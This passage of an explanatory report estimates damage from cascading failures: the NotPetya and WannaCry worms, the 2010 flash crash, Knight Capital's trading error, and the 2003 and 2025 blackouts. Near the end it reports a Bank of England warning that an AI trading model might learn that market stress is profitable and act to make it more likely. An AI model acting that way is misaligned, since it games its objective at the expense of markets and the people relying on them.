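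Once inside an organization, NotPetya spread using EternalBlue and passwords it collected from infected machines, so a single unpatched computer could expose a whole network of patched ones. Victims saw a demand for $300, but paying was useless because the attackers had kept no way to restore the data. A Ukrainian official said the worm had disabled about 10% of the country's computers, half of them beyond repair.

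About three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. The rest were spread over more than 60 countries, largely because multinational companies' Ukrainian offices shared a network with their other offices. Researchers disagree about whether the GRU intended the spread outside Ukraine. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, while economists who studied the losses describe the wider spread as inadvertent. NotPetya also infected Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's largest state-owned companies, which the GRU is very unlikely to have intended.

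### One computer in Odessa

The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on one computer in its Odessa office. The company ran 76 ports and about 800 ships, with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Its IT managers had warned that its software was out of date and its network was poorly segmented. They had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but completing it would not count toward their bonuses, and they never carried it out.

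NotPetya spread from Odessa through Maersk's global network within minutes. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect everything, and by then the worm had paralyzed 17 ports. Cranes could not load or unload, trucks queued at the gates, and refrigerated containers needed emergency power to keep their contents from spoiling. The company's booking system, the main source of its shipping revenue, was also down. After several days, employees began taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

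Maersk had backups of most of its servers but not of its *domain controllers*, the roughly 150 machines that stored the map of its network and controlled who could use what. Each was supposed to restore itself from the others if it failed, but nobody had planned for all of them failing at once. After calling hundreds of offices, the recovery team found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before the worm arrived. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

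With that copy, a team of up to 600 people rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Full recovery took nearly two months. Maersk's chairman said shipping volume fell by only 20% during the outage. He put the cost at $250 million to $300 million, though some staff thought this estimate was too low. The higher figure, which includes lost business, is about $6,100 per rebuilt machine. At that rate, a worm that ruined about 164,000 machines would cause $1 billion in damage.

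Maersk's redundant copies protected it against ordinary failures, which affect one machine at a time, but did little against a worm that could reach every copy over the same network.

### Losses passed on to customers

Maersk's figure leaves out what the outage cost its customers. The head of one American trucking association put truckers' unreimbursed costs alone in the tens of millions of dollars. In *Pirates without Borders* (2020), Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva tried to measure such losses for NotPetya as a whole.

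Researchers searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for listed firms that NotPetya had infected. They found eight whose trading partners they could trace, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug company Merck. Together, the eight reported losses of $1.8 billion, the largest of which was Merck's $670 million. The researchers then used a commercial database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those firms.

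A customer's profits might have fallen in 2017 for many other reasons. The researchers therefore compared each customer with firms in the same country and industry, and of similar size, that did not buy from any of the eight. They give the example of two American makers of medical equipment, one of which ships with Maersk and the other with a competitor that NotPetya missed. If the first one's profits fell relative to the second's after June 2017, the attack is the likely cause. In simplified form, the model is

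profit/assets = firm's usual level + trend for similar firms + β × (customer of a hit firm, after the attack) + error,

where β is the effect of the attack. This design is known as *difference-in-differences*. It is convincing only if the two groups would otherwise have moved together, and their profits did follow similar paths before 2017.

The estimate of β was −0.013, which means annual profits fell by 1.3% of assets. The typical firm in the sample earned about 5% of its assets, so this was a drop of roughly a quarter. The paper estimates a "conservative" total loss of $7.3 billion for all the customers, four times what the eight firms lost directly.

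Profits fell by 2.9% of assets for customers with one to four suppliers in the affected industry, while customers with five or more had no measurable loss. Customers also lost more when the infected firm sold specialized products.

The multiple of four is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The statistical margin on β runs from about −0.001 to −0.025, which would put the customers' loss between $0.7 billion and $14 billion. The conversion into dollars is also puzzling. The averages that Crosignani and colleagues publish for each size group suggest that the customers had combined assets of about $9 trillion. A loss of 1.3% of that would be nearly $120 billion, which seems too much for $1.8 billion in direct losses to have caused. The $7.3 billion instead matches a 1.3% fall in the customers' *profits*, which is far smaller than the change the comparison found. Crosignani and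 colleagues say only that they combined β with the number of firms, their profitability and their average assets.

Halstead and Righetti raise different objections in an appendix. When a customer of Maersk could not deliver, some of its buyers would have gone to competitors. If the comparison group includes those competitors, their extra profits widen the gap between the groups, and the method counts a transfer of business as damage. Some sales were also delayed rather than lost. Beiersdorf, a German maker of skin-care products, reported that €35 million in sales had moved from one quarter to the next. These problems would make the estimate too high. But the study also leaves out governments, hospitals, unlisted companies and every firm in Ukraine, where most of the infections were.

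Whatever their exact size, the losses do not seem to have spread far. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the infected firms' suppliers or on their customers' customers. If losses had kept growing fourfold at each step, the customers' customers would have lost about $29 billion. Small losses scattered across many firms could have gone undetected, but losses of that size probably would not have.

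The customers got through the disruption by spending cash reserves and drawing on existing bank credit lines. They paid higher interest but did not cut jobs or investment. Many also found new suppliers within six months. The researchers point out that the disruption was temporary and came during an economic expansion, when credit was easy to get. The damage from the same attack might have spread further during a banking crisis.

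### What the two worms cost

The best-known estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion, from Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser, who published no calculations. Halstead and Righetti reach a similar figure. They start with Crosignani and colleagues' estimate of $9.1 billion in direct and customer losses, then add a rough allowance for Ukraine, which raises the total to $17 billion. After considering possible biases in both directions, they settle on "the order of" $10 billion.

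They also estimated worldwide losses from Ukraine's, which the country's finance minister had put at 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million. Dividing that by an estimated 500,000 infections gives about $1,100 per infected machine. Scaling that up for richer countries gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. They trust this estimate less, because nobody can check the minister's claim and the infection count comes from one anonymous expert.

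Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* also uses the $560 million figure to argue that NotPetya's reputation is exaggerated. He traced it to a Ukrainian news report in which the minister called 0.5% of GDP his "boldest assumption", so it is an upper limit. Johansmeyer thinks the true loss could be as low as $200 million. His estimate covers Ukraine alone, so it does not contradict the $10 billion.

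Dollar totals can also understate how hard the worm hit Ukraine. A loss of $10 billion is about 0.01% of the world's annual output, while even the minister's figure of $560 million would be about 40 times as large a share of Ukraine's. Halstead and Righetti note that a dollar lost also matters more to people with low incomes.

The evidence on WannaCry is even weaker. One study put the cost to English hospitals at £5.9 million, while the British health department estimated £92 million for the NHS. Halstead and Righetti scale up the lower figure to about $1 billion worldwide, using assumptions they call highly subjective. They get an upper limit of $4 billion by using NotPetya's cost per machine.

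| Estimate | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, scaled up from hospital costs | about $1 billion | Subjective scaling from one health service |
| WannaCry, at NotPetya's cost per machine | about $4 billion | WannaCry did less damage to each machine |
| NotPetya, eight firms and their customers | $9.1 billion | Leaves out Ukraine; ignores competitors' gains |
| NotPetya, scaled up from Ukraine's losses | $2.6 billion | Rests on a claim nobody can check |
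| NotPetya, Ukraine only (Johansmeyer) | $200–560 million | Same claim, with a guessed lower end |

If lost business counts as damage, these figures suggest that NotPetya probably passed the $1 billion level in SB 53 and WannaCry may have just reached it, but neither came near $100 billion.

### Could they have caused $100 billion in damage?

Halstead and Righetti argue that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, both released in 2017, could have done so. In the worst case for WannaCry, the worm has no kill switch and no vulnerable computer has the patch, as if the attackers had used EternalBlue before Microsoft knew of the flaw. The worm could then have reached about 400 million computers. In the worst case for NotPetya, the worm spreads worldwide as thoroughly as the real one spread in Ukraine.

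In the first calculation, the number of infected machines starts at 230,000, WannaCry's total after seven hours, and keeps doubling every 1.2 hours. It reaches 24 million after eight more hours. If damage grows in proportion, the cost is $210 billion at that point and $3.9 trillion five hours later.

Halstead and Righetti consider these results too high. Growth slows as a worm runs out of machines to infect, and defenders would use the extra hours to patch computers or disconnect them. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close, so losing the rest adds less damage. They judge that the slowing spread makes totals above $200 billion less plausible, and that the slower growth in damage does the same for totals above $100 billion.

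The constant doubling time is also doubtful because seven hours allows fewer than six doublings at that rate, which would turn one infected machine into about 57. To reach 230,000, WannaCry must either have started on thousands of machines or have spread much faster at first. If it was already slowing by the afternoon, projecting the same rate into the night overstates the danger.

Two further calculations extend NotPetya's effect on Ukraine to the whole world. A loss of 0.5% of world output would be $408 billion, but this figure again depends on the finance minister's claim. If the worm instead destroyed 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, replacing them at $500 each would cost $50 billion, not counting lost business. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, which seems to be an arithmetic error.)

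The last estimate comes from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, which in 2019 published three scenarios of ransomware that spreads by email and then through company networks. In these scenarios, the ransomware encrypts between 30 million and about 73 million computers and causes losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. The cost per computer is about $2,700, much less than Halstead and Righetti's $17,000 for NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti rely on these scenarios in settling on a figure of about $100 billion.

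At Lloyd's cost per computer, $100 billion in damage would require about 37 million ruined machines. That is about 9% of the 400 million that could have been vulnerable, but 160 times as many as WannaCry had infected when Hutchins registered the address. Removing the kill switch alone would have done less damage, because many owners had already installed the patch. Kryptos Logic estimates tens of billions of dollars for that case.

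The $100 billion figure applies to the computers of 2017. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 machine that WannaCry had infected, and security software has since become better at detecting when a computer suddenly starts contacting many others. For a major worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. They add that without knowing what the worm could do, nobody can say how well current defenses would work.

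## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The crash spread through a feedback loop in which selling caused more selling, rather than by copying itself as a worm does. A legal and fairly routine order probably helped to start the loop.

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report five months after the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. The account begins with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000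 that day.

### The afternoon, minute by minute

By 2:30 p.m. New York time, worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones Industrial Average down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy cushion the price when somebody sells, and those for E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. The regulators did not name the company, but according to Fortune (2015), Reuters identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or speed. It had made a sale at least this large once in the previous year, when it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took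 more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

Many of the first contracts went to *high-frequency traders*, firms that use computers to trade rapidly and seldom hold much for long. These firms built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-mini fell about 3% in those minutes.

With few other buyers, the fast traders began passing contracts to one another, and the regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%. Standing offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

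At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while the price was climbing.

Individual shares were still falling. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets had been buying cheap E-minis and selling shares, or funds that hold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares, trading systems paused automatically after the sharp price moves. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed trading cautiously, and a significant number withdrew altogether.

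The falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a share drops below a chosen price. For some of these orders, there were no real buyers left, only *stub quotes*, unrealistic placeholder prices that dealers posted because a rule required them to always quote a price. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, according to *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

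Most shares were back at sensible prices by 3:00, and the E-mini had nearly regained its earlier level by 3:08. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades that had been made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The main indexes closed down about 3%. At its lowest, the Dow was nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close, but nearly half of that fall came before the sudden plunge.

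### How selling led to more selling

The regulators' account describes a loop with these steps:

1. The fund company's program sells E-minis, and fast traders buy many of them.
2. The fast traders reach the limit of what they will hold and start selling, largely to one another.
3. Trading volume jumps, so the program sells faster.
4. The price falls, and traders who link the markets buy E-minis and sell shares, so share prices fall too.
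5. The falls trigger stop-loss orders and cause cautious firms to stop buying.
6. With fewer buyers left, each further sale moves prices more, which sets off more of steps 4 and 5.

The program was weak because it treated trading volume as a sign of demand. If two traders pass one contract back and forth ten times, the market records ten trades but gains no new buyer. A program set to sell 9% of volume would then sell almost one more contract.

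The reproduction number, R, can also describe that part of the loop. If each contract the program sells sets off *h* other trades in the next minute, the program responds by selling 0.09*h* more contracts, so R is 0.09*h* and reaches 1 when *h* is about 11. That is a lot of trades from one sale, but perhaps not impossible at the worst moment, when fast traders were trading about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. The program could not have kept this up for long because it had only 75,000 contracts to sell, but the other steps in the loop had no such limit.

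### The dispute over the cause

The regulators concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if the program ignores price, but they did not blame the sale alone. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and pointed to bad news from Europe and a shortage of buyers.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected on the day the report came out. It called the sale a legitimate hedge and pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini trading (CME Group, 2010). In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the fund company accounted for less than 5% of sales, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group had an obvious interest in defending its market, but its figures agree with the regulators'. A share below 5% is also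 roughly what one would expect from a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, those sales would be 4.5% of the current minute's volume.

A share of total volume is a poor measure of the sale's importance, because volume includes all the contracts that fast traders traded back and forth. The regulators also did a separate count of only those investors who were clearly reducing or increasing their holdings. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts exceeded the gap of about 30,000. Without them, these investors' buying and selling would have roughly balanced, though some of the others might have behaved differently.

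In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether fast traders had worsened the crash by changing their behavior. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the more than 15,000 accounts involved. They picked the 16 most active accounts among those that traded throughout the day without building up large positions. For both the three ordinary days and the crash, they compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price. They found no significant change in this relationship while prices fell.

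The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower firms with a similar role held at most 1,500. Together they could absorb only a small part of a gap of 30,000 contracts, so the crash could have happened without any of them panicking or malfunctioning.

Fast traders' ordinary habits may still have been harmful in a market with so few buyers. On normal days, they did about 34% of the selling that took up existing offers to buy, but 55% of it for the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down. They tended to use up the last offers at one price just before the market moved to a lower one, and the pattern was similar on the day of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues' study gives only limited independent support to the regulators' account of the fund company's sale, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of it and some of its authors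 had worked for the CFTC.

In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. He used *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program kept large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, where they were unlikely to trade, and moved them as the price moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), it modified orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May. The sell orders amounted to between $170 million and just over $200 million, or 20% to 29% of all standing offers to sell.

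Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016 and admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In the CFTC's parallel case, a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that his criminal sentence was a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors with other cases.

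Sarao pleaded guilty, but his part in the crash remains uncertain. He canceled his sell orders at 2:40, a minute or so before the steepest fall began. The orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, which is roughly the CFTC's case, but canceling them removed a large block of apparent supply, which should have supported the price if anything.

Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They studied the E-mini's order book at millisecond intervals and found little or no relationship between orders as far from the market price as his and later price moves. They support the regulators' explanation that the fund company's sale hit an already unsettled market. They cannot rule out that some trading programs reacted to Sarao's orders, because nobody outside the firms knows what those programs were designed to respond to. They add that the market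 was alarmingly fragile if such a small trader could have set off the crash.

Another possible factor is that US shares trade on many exchanges. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, presents suggestive evidence that traders stopped evening out prices between markets. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, reports that the first shares to show price gaps between markets were also the first to crash. When traders stop linking the markets, a seller can reach only the buyers in one of them. This explanation fits with the others, because a large sale pushes prices down further in a small market.

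### Would the crash have continued without the seller?

The switch-off test has no clear answer here, because the fund company's program ran throughout the crash. During the steepest minutes, others made more than 95% of the sales, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Stopping the program at 2:41 would have removed some of the selling pressure, but the fast traders would still have had contracts to sell. Stopping it at 2:45 would have made little difference to the fall, since the market recovered while the program sold 40,000 more contracts.

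An AI agent asked to hedge a large portfolio could start a similar process without doing anything that looks dangerous. The act that starts it might be choosing one setting on a selling program. The size of the order would be a poor guide to the risk, as the fund company's earlier sale shows.

In the summer of 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code in the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. According to Finextra, the system sent more than four million orders in the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC found that Knight had traded more than 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, another Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody had acted on them.

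The mistake nearly bankrupted Knight before a group of investors rescued it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The losses did not spread beyond Knight because they came from trading at bad prices. Its trading partners gained what it lost, so they had no reason to start selling too. They might have lost money as well if Knight had failed before paying for its shares.

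In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped by about 1% and recovered within minutes, after the news agency and the White House denied the report. A single message prompted thousands of people and programs to sell, so the hackers did not need to trade themselves. The fall was brief because the claim was easy to disprove. A false report about a bank's hidden losses could take much longer to refute, and customers who withdrew their money in the meantime could put the bank in real trouble.

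### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that stops or limits trading after a sharp price move. CME's version paused trading for five seconds when a chain of stop orders would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, a little over half a percent. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. This gave buy orders time to build up while no sales were pushing the price down. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to assess a market, so many of the buyers who returned were probably programs.

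The regulators and CME Group credit the pause with stopping the fall, and the timing supports this. Aldrich and colleagues point to another possible cause of the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been increasingly delayed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labeling the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The regulators doubted that data delays were the main cause of the crash. Both explanations for the recovery could be partly right, since the pause may have allowed the data to catch up.

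The automatic pauses inside trading firms had the opposite effect to CME's. A halt across a whole market stops buyers and sellers together, but when individual firms paused their own systems, many potential buyers left while stop-loss orders kept triggering sales. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed much of the demand for shares.

In 2010 the stock market had circuit breakers only for the market as a whole. They halted trading only if the Dow fell at least 10%, and the crash stopped just short of that. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. It extended the trial to more shares and some funds in September. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing this with a system called *limit up-limit down*, which blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses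 trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The market-wide halts now come sooner, after falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. They stopped trading on four days in March 2020, during the panic over COVID-19.

These rules would probably have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010, but they cover only US shares and closely related products. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a similar burst of extreme price moves in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal".

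### AI systems that act alike

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading firms using similar AI models or data might take similar positions and react the same way under stress, amplifying a shock. It also said that a trading model could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks.

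AI had not yet caused a crash of this kind, so the Bank based its warning on reasoning about how such systems might behave. The events of 2010 support part of that warning. Many firms stopped buying at nearly the same time because their systems had similar safety limits. This required neither advanced AI nor any communication between them. More capable systems might do better, for example by recognizing that a share in a healthy company is not worth one cent, but that would help only if some of them were willing to buy while others were selling.

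### When a price fall does lasting damage

The crash erased about $1 trillion in market value within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is ten times the $100 billion threshold, but it is a loss in the value of shares at their latest price, and the market recovered nearly all of it.

The lasting losses fell mainly on people who sold at the wrong moment. About $56 billion of shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, and more than 98% of the shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. If all of those had sold at the full 10% discount, the sellers would have lost roughly $6 billion. The true figure was surely much lower, and their losses were the buyers' gains. But someone whose stop-loss order sold at half the normal price had to accept the loss, because the exchanges canceled only trades at prices at least 60% away from normal.

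Prices recovered quickly because the companies behind the shares were no worse off at 2:45 p.m. than at 2:30. Once buyers trusted the prices on their screens, each further fall gave them more reason to buy. No similar mechanism reduces the number of infections after a worm spreads.

A price fall does more lasting harm when it reflects real losses or lasts long enough to force people to sell. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares must provide more collateral as prices drop, and many can raise the money only by selling. Even then, the wider economy may avoid a recession. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by almost 23% and took nearly two years to regain its earlier peak, but the US economy kept growing. In 2008, by contrast, banks that relied heavily on short-term borrowing lost money on mortgage investments. Their lenders lent them less, the banks sold assets and cut their own lending, and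 a deep recession followed.

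## The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal

A power grid cannot pause the way the Chicago exchange could when it stopped trading for five seconds while buyers returned. Grids store very little electricity, so generators must match demand from moment to moment. On 14 August 2003, a few power lines failed in Ohio, leading to a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal, which serve a similar number of people, collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

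### How one failure leads to the next

When a power line disconnects, its load shifts at once to the other paths between power stations and customers, whether or not they can carry it safely. A line that carries more current gets hotter, expands and sags. If it sags into a tree, it short-circuits.

Devices called *relays* protect the equipment by measuring current and voltage. When the readings indicate danger, a relay automatically disconnects, or *trips*, the line or generator. This prevents expensive damage but shifts the load to other equipment. Some relays also trip lines that are merely overloaded, because a high current combined with a low voltage can look like a distant short circuit.

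Failures can also spread through voltage. Besides the power that runs lamps and motors, a grid carries *reactive power*, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. If a plant trips while absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises at neighboring plants, and their relays may trip them too.

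Operators try to run a grid so that losing any single line or generator would not overload the rest. In that state, the reproduction number R is close to zero, since one failure causes no others. Each loss that operators do not make up for brings the grid closer to the point where the next loss will spread.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to the area around Cleveland and Akron, where FirstEnergy ran the grid. At 1:31 p.m. a 597-megawatt generating unit on Lake Erie tripped. FirstEnergy had to import more power, and by 3:00 imports met 21% of its demand.

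Shortly after 2:14, the software that alerted FirstEnergy's operators to equipment failures stopped working, and it had no alarm for its own failure. The control system was still collecting accurate data, but the operators did not know they needed to search through it by hand. The main server running the alarm software failed at 2:41 and its backup at 2:54. IT staff were working on the servers, but for over an hour nobody in the control room understood that the computers were not working properly.

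The regional grid coordinator, MISO, used a program to estimate the state of the grid. At 12:15 the program produced a bad result because it had outdated information about one line. An analyst corrected the error, forgot to turn the program's automatic schedule back on, and went to lunch. The program was not fully back in service until 4:04.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major transmission lines failed after touching trees. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, which made them sag further. But none of the three lines was overloaded, so the Task Force blames overgrown trees. A tree-trimming crew saw and reported the second contact but named the wrong line.

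Other people had been phoning FirstEnergy with warnings. At 2:32 a neighboring utility asked about a shared line that had briefly tripped, and FirstEnergy's operators replied that they had seen nothing. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times about unstable voltage, saying on the third call that the plant was close to tripping. FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms on their screens, so they assumed the trouble was on another utility's system.

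Power from the three failed lines moved onto smaller ones, and sixteen of these eventually failed too. At 4:05:57 another major line, Sammis–Star, tripped while carrying more than 120% of its rated load. Its relay had responded to the high current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit farther away, although the line had not touched anything.

### The last chance to intervene

The Task Force considers 4:05:57 the last moment to avert the cascade. It calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the blackout. The cut would have been about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand and about a fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts that customers lost. Nobody ordered it because nobody understood how serious the situation was.

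Over the next five minutes, thirteen more important lines tripped on relays like the one at Sammis–Star. The settings of these relays strongly affected how long operators had to act. Without the relays, the lines might have stayed in service much longer. One smaller line had lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal load. The Task Force thinks a slower decline might have given operators 15 minutes to an hour to recognize the problem and cut demand.

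The Task Force is not entirely consistent about whether automatic equipment could still have helped after 4:05:57. In one passage it rules this out because the relays acted too quickly. In another it suggests that equipment that cuts demand when voltage falls, which northeast Ohio lacked, might have acted by 4:09:06 and kept the overloads from spreading. The second view seems more plausible, since the grid was still settling after each failure during those three minutes.

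The grid stopped returning to a stable state at about 4:10:36. By then lines from the south and west could no longer supply Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit, so power surged toward those cities around the other side of Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. At one point the flow between Ontario and Michigan swung from 3,700 megawatts westward to 2,100 megawatts eastward in half a second.

More than 508 generating units had shut down by 4:13. Only 29 shut down in the first 4 minutes and 41 seconds after Sammis–Star tripped, and the rest followed in less than two and a half minutes.

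### Why the 2003 blackout stopped spreading

The relays that spread the cascade also ended it by splitting the grid, at a place no operator had chosen. Long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped quickly when the surge reached them, and by 4:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The areas to the south and west were left with about 3,700 megawatts more generation than they needed, and most of them kept power.

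Distance also weakened the disturbance, and dense networks of high-voltage lines absorbed it better than sparse ones. Operators in several eastern regions had prepared for a hot afternoon by keeping more reactive power in reserve, which helped support the voltage there.

The separated area then broke into *islands*, groups of generators and customers no longer connected to the other groups. An island can keep running only if its supply matches its demand. Automatic equipment disconnected customers to balance the two, cutting demand in New York by 10,648 megawatts. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept power, but many other islands went dark. The cascade could not spread further once the lines between areas had disconnected.

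### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

According to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, this was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind. ENTSO-E set up a 49-member panel to investigate. The voltage in Spain was too high, whereas in Ohio in 2003 it had been too low.

The ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the panel's findings, give this sequence:

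| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation in the flow of power |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 megawatts |
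| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The response to the oscillations made the collapse more likely, though the oscillations did not directly cause it. Operators reduced exports and reconnected lines inside Spain. This calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded line can supply more reactive power than it absorbs. When the voltage was low during the oscillations, operators had also switched off some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, which then had to be switched back on manually. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

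Most of Spain's renewable plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in constant proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate the effect for a typical setting, at which a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output. At that setting, the 500-megawatt reduction removed about 100 units of absorption. The transformer near Granada tripped nine seconds later, removing another 165.

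The voltage on the main grid near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts at that moment, below even the 420-kilovolt limit that most of Europe uses, but the relay was measuring the voltage on the other side of the transformer. As Albustami and Taha explain, a relay there can reach its limit while the main grid still looks normal, because the transformer's settings adjust too slowly to compensate for a sudden rise. Operators often do not receive these local measurements.

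Albustami and Taha use a ratio to estimate whether one trip will cause another. In simplified form, it is

voltage rise at the next plant ÷ margin left before that plant trips.

Suppose the loss of one plant raises the voltage at ten others by 2 kilovolts. If each has a margin of 4 kilovolts, the ratio of rise to margin is 0.5 and none trips. If the voltage has already crept up without anything breaking, and each margin is only 1 kilovolt, the ratio is 2 and all ten trip unless fast controls bring the voltage down first. In simulations of a large artificial grid, a fuller version of this method flagged every event that led to further trips within the short time the relays took to act.

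### Causes and failed defenses in 2025

Spain had very little margin between its grid's permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Its rules sometimes allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that level. Others tripped below it because their owners had set the relays wrongly. Many rooftop solar systems also switched off as the voltage rose. This increased demand on the main grid but reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage further.

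The automatic emergency systems in Spain and Portugal worked as designed and disconnected customers. They were built mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency of the current. Cutting demand would have relieved the overloaded lines in Ohio, but in Spain it could raise the voltage further, because it disconnects equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines carrying less power.

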